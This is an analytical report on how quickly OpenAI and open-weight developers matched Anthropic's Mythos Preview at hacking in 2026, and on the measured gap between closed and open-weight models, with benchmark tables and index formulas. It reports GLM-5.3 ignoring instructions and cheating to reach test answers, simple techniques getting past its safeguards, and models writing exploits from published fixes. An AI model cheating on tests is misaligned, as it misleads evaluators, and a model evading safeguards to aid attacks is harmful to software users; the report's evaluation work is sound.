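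OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within 16 days. Open-weight developers took longer. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close in August, and a Moonshot model may have overtaken Mythos Preview in November. By then Anthropic had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and its public list marked 217 of them as fixed.

### Six months of widening access

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
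|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff have a version of the model | −42 |
| March | A draft of the announcement leaks | |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Mythos 5 and a safeguarded public model, Fable 5 | 63 |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | 100 |
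| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals | 182 |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which builds rival models. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

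Anthropic wanted to sell models of this class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards on a less capable model first. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company let more organisations into Glasswing in early June. A few days later it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after the launch, the Trump administration was still debating how best to release both models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

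The October tiers replaced a single list of partners with an application process. Security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work, and approved teams get models that block fewer hacking requests. Glasswing's existing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Hacking requires finding a flaw and then building an exploit for it, and Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap forward in both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and found much better support for the leap in building exploits.

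Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one score, the Cyber-ECI, and fitted a straight line to the trend in scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

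Newer, harder tests separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Some people had argued that GPT-5.5 was just as good, which would have made Anthropic's caution look like marketing. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one in April. Several of the benchmarks in use were also too easy, and a test can't show which of two models is better if both score near the maximum.

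The case for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations, and the total exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But those organisations had also just received a lot of free computing to look for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same ones with as much computing. AISLE, a startup, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier once somebody has pointed to the right code.

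Curl, a program for transferring data, was a harder test because it is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Evidence from one project isn't conclusive, especially one so thoroughly searched, but it suggests that earlier models had already found most of the flaws there were to find.

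Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it wastes less of people's time. It is good at building exploits, so it can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, noticed few false positives. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide what to fix first.

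### How quickly OpenAI caught up

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested both companies' models with their filters switched off. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for two hacking tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component and gets partial credit for each stage it reaches. CTF Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

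| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| CTF Archive | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored five points higher on the puzzles, but each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the difference could easily be chance. It scored 16 points lower on ExploitBench, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on a difficult network in three of ten attempts, which no other model had managed by June. So 16 days after the announcement, customers had an equivalent of Mythos Preview for typical hacking puzzles, but not for building exploits.

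OpenAI closed the remaining gap by autumn, but the exact date is unclear. In its own comparison in mid-August, Z.ai ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above GLM-5.3, which had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore at worst about three points below Mythos Preview's score in CAISI's test, and may have been above it. By October GPT-6 Astra had clearly overtaken Mythos Preview, scoring 171 to 165 on the Cyber-ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI therefore took between four and six months to fully match Mythos Preview, or less if GPT-5.6 Sol had done so before Z.ai's comparison.

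GPT-5.5 was on general sale, so its launch weakened Glasswing's exclusivity almost at once. But OpenAI could still cut off attackers who used the model, which it couldn't have done if it had published the weights.

### Open-weight models from June to August

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the open-weight lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded novice could solve to eight that would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. The other was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack by itself, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

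GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks.

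CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 at hacking. Neither agency found that GLM-5.2 was close to Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

GLM-5.2 was already useful to attackers. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker who needs only one success can partly make up for using a weaker model by making more attempts for the same money.

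In the two institutes' joint test in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench but never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

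However, K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network without human help, if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through.

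### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement over its ability

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks while testing its safeguards.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own scores for the model. On CyberGym, a test with 1,507 known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. The difference is about ten flaws, and Epoch AI had judged in June that the leading models had essentially exhausted this test. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is more informative. CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview was 57.2%, but results from different testers can easily differ by those 2.8 points. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%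 in CAISI's own report and 24% in its joint report with AISI.

Anthropic largely agreed with Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that "those models have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The news site eSecurity Planet reported that GLM-5.3 performed almost as well as Mythos Preview in exploit tests (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026).

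Both companies had reasons to rate GLM-5.3 highly, since Z.ai was advertising it and Anthropic was warning of the danger of a competitor's product. Independent testers support part of the claim. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits, which agrees with Z.ai's scores. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

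GLM-5.3 did less well on broader tests. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leaders. If GLM-5.3 attempted each scenario equally often, it succeeded in at most 3/13, or 23%, of its runs. Mythos Preview had completed 29% of its runs on another Irregular benchmark, but the comparison is fair only if the two sets of scenarios are equally hard.

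*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 ignored instructions and cheated to reach some of its correct answers. A test that checks only the final answer could therefore overrate the model.

Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a Cyber-ECI score of 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Closed models had gained six points between April and October, so GLM-5.3's five-point gap to Mythos Preview equals several months of progress at that pace. Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores depend on only a few tests.

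*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) derived the lag in its title from these scores. That lag and AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months use different end dates, so comparing them doesn't show that the gap has stopped shrinking. AISI counted from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that equalled it. Lee and Barry published on 16 October and counted back from that month to when closed models had scored about 160. The first closed model above that level was Mythos Preview, 192 days before they published. If they had counted back from Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 instead, the same scores would have given a lag of about four to five months.

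### Had anyone published an equivalent by December?

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days after 7 April | ExploitBench | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 70 | 21% to 24% | Far behind |
| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July | 111 | 32% | Far behind |
| GLM-5.3 | Due about 28 August | 143 | 54%, by Z.ai's own test | Close at building exploits, behind overall |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 211 | Possibly 81%, by Moonshot's own test | Possibly ahead |

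By October, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview in the skill that most alarmed Anthropic, but had not equalled it in every area.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have done so in November. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). K3 had scored 33%, almost exactly what AISI and CAISI measured for it on ExploitBench, so Moonshot probably used the same test. If so, even K3.1 Pro's reduced score is well above Mythos Preview's 57%.

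K3.1 Pro's general ability makes this plausible. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it only 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. But the hacking score was reported by the model's own developer and comes from one test, which may not be ExploitBench. Still, an open-weight model had probably matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by December. The evidence that one had matched it at long attacks on whole networks is much weaker.

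In April Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up. The six months ended in early October, between GLM-5.3's near miss and K3.1 Pro's possible success, so his forecast was about right. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

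GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within five months, so Z.ai must have improved far faster than the trend. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, and open-weight models were another four to seven months behind that trend. On the trend, an open-weight model would have caught up after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. Scaling01's forecast for general ability, March 2027, falls at the start of that range. Z.ai's decision to train specifically for hacking probably explains some of its speed, and it might not have made that decision without Mythos Preview's example.

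Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February. Counting from then, the preparation window lasted about 185 days if GLM-5.3 was close enough to it, or 253 days if only K3.1 Pro was. Anthropic and its first partners had most of that time. Everyone else had six weeks less, apart from any warning they took from the March leak, and organisations outside Glasswing had to prepare without the model.

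### What defenders found and fixed

Large organisations with their own security staff used the time well. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Palo Alto Networks publicly credited frontier models with a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. In its May update, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in total.

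Progress was slower in open-source software, much of which depends on small teams or volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Outside security firms helped check 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, according to an article reposted on longform.social. They agreed with the severity rating for 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked. If that rate held for the rest, Mythos Preview had found about 3,900 serious flaws.

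This table combines Anthropic's public figures with later counts of them by the security company VulnCheck. The May figures for reports and fixes cover only serious flaws, and the November figure for reports excludes flaws already fixed.

| | May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 75 | 202 | 217 |

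VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total but only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 entries Anthropic had listed publicly by November. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The remaining 5,276 included 217 that had been fixed, 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported, and 193 that it had yet to report.

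About 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported were marked as fixed. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, but this is less fair because nobody had checked most of those findings and some will turn out not to be flaws.

The true number of fixes is certainly higher than 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed, and notes that Anthropic updates the list only occasionally. Many of the reports were also recent, but more than 2,000 had reached maintainers by early September, and a serious bug takes about two weeks to fix on average. If the list is even close to complete, most maintainers were not keeping up.

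The delays began before maintainers received any reports. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that by 8 October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic responded by letting projects request a scan and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything at once. This shifts the checking to people who were already short of time. In May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

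Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 described no real vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic claimed that 94.2% of its findings were real, but that figure may mostly cover reports that people had checked before sending.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low count could mean that the other flaws weren't worth attacking, or that the head start worked as intended and defenders fixed them before anyone could exploit them.

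### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

A fix protects people only once they have installed it. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code days or weeks before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw is. Writing an exploit for that flaw used to take expertise few people had. In a study of this interval, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could write exploits without human help for 8 of 18 recent browser fixes. Anthropic's public models could do this for fewer of them, even with their safeguards off.

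By October attackers could do the same with a downloaded model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. They succeeded for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

GLM-5.3 could do this without equaling Mythos Preview because the fix indicated where the flaw was. The defenders' head start against this kind of attack was over by October at the latest, regardless of how the models scored on broader indexes. Glasswing also added to the problem, since every fix its partners published gave attackers another clue. Developers can reduce the risk by delivering updates sooner after publishing the code, which may now protect users more than finding more flaws would.

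Late that month, after a run of critical disclosures that people were calling "Black October", Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views on the danger of open-weight models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He thought the reports of overworked security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into fixing the internet's software. The number of disclosures alone can't show whether he was right, because it rises both when defenders search harder and when attackers do.

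## The measured gap between closed and open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

Timing how long others take to match one famous model gives a single lag. Since 2023, researchers have also tracked the gap continuously by comparing the best open-weight model on any given day with earlier closed models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about one month to ten, mostly because they use different tests and define a match differently. By most measures, open-weight models have been two to eight months behind since mid-2024. They took more than a year to match GPT-4, so the gap is much smaller than it was in 2023, but it has risen and fallen since then.

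### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it can't separate models that all score near zero or near 100%. Developers also run different sets of tests, so a plain average would compare models that had sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles both problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

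expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the scores alone, choosing the values that best reproduce those scores. A model gets a high C by doing well on benchmarks where most others do badly. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

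For example, WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The index has the same weaknesses as the test scores it combines. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 14 tests, most of them old, for which the index relies on developers' own scores. The index also reduces capability to a single number, whereas *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* estimates four skills separately, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. A general gap can therefore hide a wider one in a particular skill, such as the six to seven months that Lee and Barry found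 for hacking.

### From a score to a number of months

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published that May. Its lag is the time since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.2) and GPT-5.1 (149.7) all scored lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind.

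This slightly understates the gap, because Gemini 3 Pro is a little better than Kimi K2.6. Counting from GPT-5 Pro, the last leader that Kimi K2.6 passed, gives 195 days, which overstates the gap. A straight line between those two closed models reaches 151.6 in late October 2025, which gives 177 days.

The uncertainty in the score matters more. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, the first closed model to reach the lower figure, was released 256 days before Kimi K2.6. No closed model in the table had reached the upper figure by 20 April. The score alone is therefore consistent with any gap from zero to just over eight months.

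However, the errors in two models' scores tend to be correlated, because the scores depend on many of the same tests. Epoch AI accounts for this by comparing models in pairs. It repeatedly draws a random set of results from the existing benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refits the index each time. It treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the draws.

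Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 scored 134.8, which put it about ten months behind closed models at its release. By May 2026, the same model's score had risen to 140.6 and its lag had shrunk to about seven months.

### Three months, four months or six

Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and seven points between January 2023 and October 2025. Its May 2026 analysis found an average gap of four months and eight points for the first five months of 2026. The four-month figure uses a test that favors open-weight models, counting one as caught up if it wins just 5% of the draws. Requiring it to have the higher score lengthens the gap to six months, a bigger difference than the change between the two periods.

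The average gap since 2023 is three months, much shorter than the 16 months Meta took to surpass GPT-4, partly because the test is lenient but more because of the averaging. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and counts back to the last day when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Suppose the two sides are level until a closed developer releases a better model, and an open-weight model matches it a year later. The daily gap grows from zero to twelve months over that year, so it averages six.

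Raschka's figures, which use an index from Artificial Analysis, show the gap growing between open-weight releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December, 29 days later, no better open-weight model had come out, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Figures quoted on the day of an open-weight release therefore show the gap at its smallest.

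Unlike the lag in months, the gap in points jumps as soon as a closed developer releases a much better model. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model in Epoch AI's table was GPT-5.4 Pro, six points ahead. The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated at 161. Including it would have widened the gap to more than nine points without changing the lag in months.

Converting points into time also requires a rate of progress:

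months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Closed models took eight and a half months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about six points a year, so eight points would have taken sixteen months. The gap in months can therefore halve while the gap in points stays the same.

### Public and private tests

The analysis of 17 benchmarks that timed DeepSeek-R1 against o1-preview found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions are not published. It attributed the difference to developers of open-weight models tuning them to public tests, failing to filter the questions out of their training data, or both. Epoch AI likewise thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private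 tests.

CAISI found a similar split when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI selected, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its selection in advance, so it couldn't pick tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |
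|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | Public | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 73% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 41% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | No result | 63% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the last two. This fits the idea that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, but a tendency for weaker models to fall further behind on harder tests, whoever makes them, could explain much of it too. Every model in the table scored 87% or more on the science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, also came close to Opus 4.6 on the public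 tests and fell 19 points behind on PortBench.

Two other possible biases would make the 17-benchmark analysis overstate the gap. People who run private tests often send the questions to open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The first model to pass a given mark has also often been a little lucky, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score. The estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be too high, but estimates of two to three months based on some public indexes are probably too low for unfamiliar work.

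Indexes also weight skills differently. Using Artificial Analysis's main index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates a lag of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) instead found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Kimi K3, which had topped Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, shows the same disagreement. Scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Clark suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks, though he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. The shorter estimate is reasonable for a company that wants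 help building websites, but not for a mathematician.

### Models missing from the comparison

All these estimates compare models by release date, but a laboratory may have a model long before releasing it. Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, the first closed model to score that high, had been released 100 days earlier, but OpenAI had announced it the previous December, 217 days before Alibaba's release. If the announced version was already as good as the one OpenAI later released, the replication lag was more than twice the gap between the release dates.

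Counting from the end of training would change the comparison only if one side held its finished models back longer than the other. Scaling01 thinks this happens, and guesses that more thorough safety testing in American laboratories could add about a month to the gap. In July 2026, the same analyst suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. Outsiders can't check this without the laboratories' internal dates. If the suspicion is right, withholding strong models reduces the measured gap without bringing outsiders any closer to having them.

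### Whether the gap has shrunk since 2023

The table below shows the lags for earlier open-weight leaders, calculated the same way as for Kimi K2.6, using Epoch AI's May 2026 scores. Each lag starts at the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model.

| Open-weight model | Country | Released | Score | First closed model at that level | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
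| Llama 3 70B | US | 18 April 2024 | 122.7 | GPT-4 | 401 |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 7 June 2024 | 125.7 | GPT-4 | 451 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 23 July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 19 September 2024 | 129.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | o1 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 174 |
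| Qwen3-235B (July version) | China | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 229 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 |

The lag fell from 451 days to 33 in less than seven weeks of 2024. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 3.4 points higher than Qwen2-72B, but closed models had improved so slowly after GPT-4 that those few points covered more than a year of their progress. (Counted from GPT-4o, Llama's lag is 71 days.)

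The gap widened after that drop. The four models released from July 2024 to January 2025 were 69 days behind on average, and the five released from May 2025 to April 2026 were 166 days behind. The exact averages mean little because there are few models and their scores are uncertain, but the 17-benchmark analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. The steady narrowing that Cloutier and colleagues reported depends on using different tests for each era.

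The gap probably narrowed again in the second half of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at five points on Epoch AI's index as of 1 September, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert judged that K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five months. On Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the same index in 2024, so by that measure open-weight models were about as close in July 2024 as in November 2026.

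Past trends have been a poor guide to when the gap might close. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to open-weight models' shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on Artificial Analysis's newer index.

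Mozilla's figures invite a similar forecast. They concern the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

Mozilla found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models, faster than for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either doubling time would change that estimate greatly.

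### Chinese and American open-weight models

Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese developers took roughly 14 months to match GPT-4, and R1 came out about 4 months after o1-preview.

The seven-month average includes closed Chinese models as well as open-weight ones, but leaves out American open-weight models such as Llama. When the 17-benchmark analysis counted only Chinese open-weight models, its results hardly changed from July 2024 onwards, but the gap before then was notably larger. Since late 2024 the best open-weight models have nearly all been Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models has largely been a gap between China and the United States.

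American open-weight models have been further behind the closed frontier than Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's o1 had passed eight months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released eleven days before gpt-oss-120b, scored five points higher. When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, Raschka found that Ergo was level with Claude Fable 5 and 175 days behind the closed frontier.

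Two days later, Ergo was 177 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If American developers had been the only ones to publish weights, the measured gap that day would have been almost twice as long. The gap therefore depends on whether a few Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, which they have not always done. Lambert notes that Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed before it promised in July 2026 to release the weights of Qwen 3.8.

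## What shortened the lag: computing costs, shared knowledge, data, leaks and distillation

Outsiders took about six months to publish a copy of GPT-2, more than two years to publish a model that clearly equalled GPT-3, and four months to match o1-preview. Each lag in the table runs from the developer's announcement.

| Model and announcement | First rival match | First open-weight match | What the developer kept secret | What helped the followers |
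|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Private copies by August 2019, exact dates unknown | 6 months (OpenGPT-2) | Full-size weights, training code, dataset | Public code, a public archive of links, donated chips |
| GPT-3, 28 May 2020 | 7 months (Gopher) | 23 to 26 months if OPT-175B or BLOOM counts, otherwise more than 29 | Weights, training code, dataset | Published design, cheaper computing, public software and data |
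| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 3.5 months (Claude) | 12 months (Mixtral) | Weights, design, training settings, data | Better base models, some of them downloadable |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 15 to 16 months (Qwen2-72B, Llama 3.1 405B) | The same, and the model's size | More chips, more efficient training, experienced staff |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 10 weeks in mathematics, 4 months broadly (DeepSeek) | 11 weeks in mathematics (QwQ), 4 months broadly (R1) | Training method, full reasoning text | A strong, cheap base model and earlier research |
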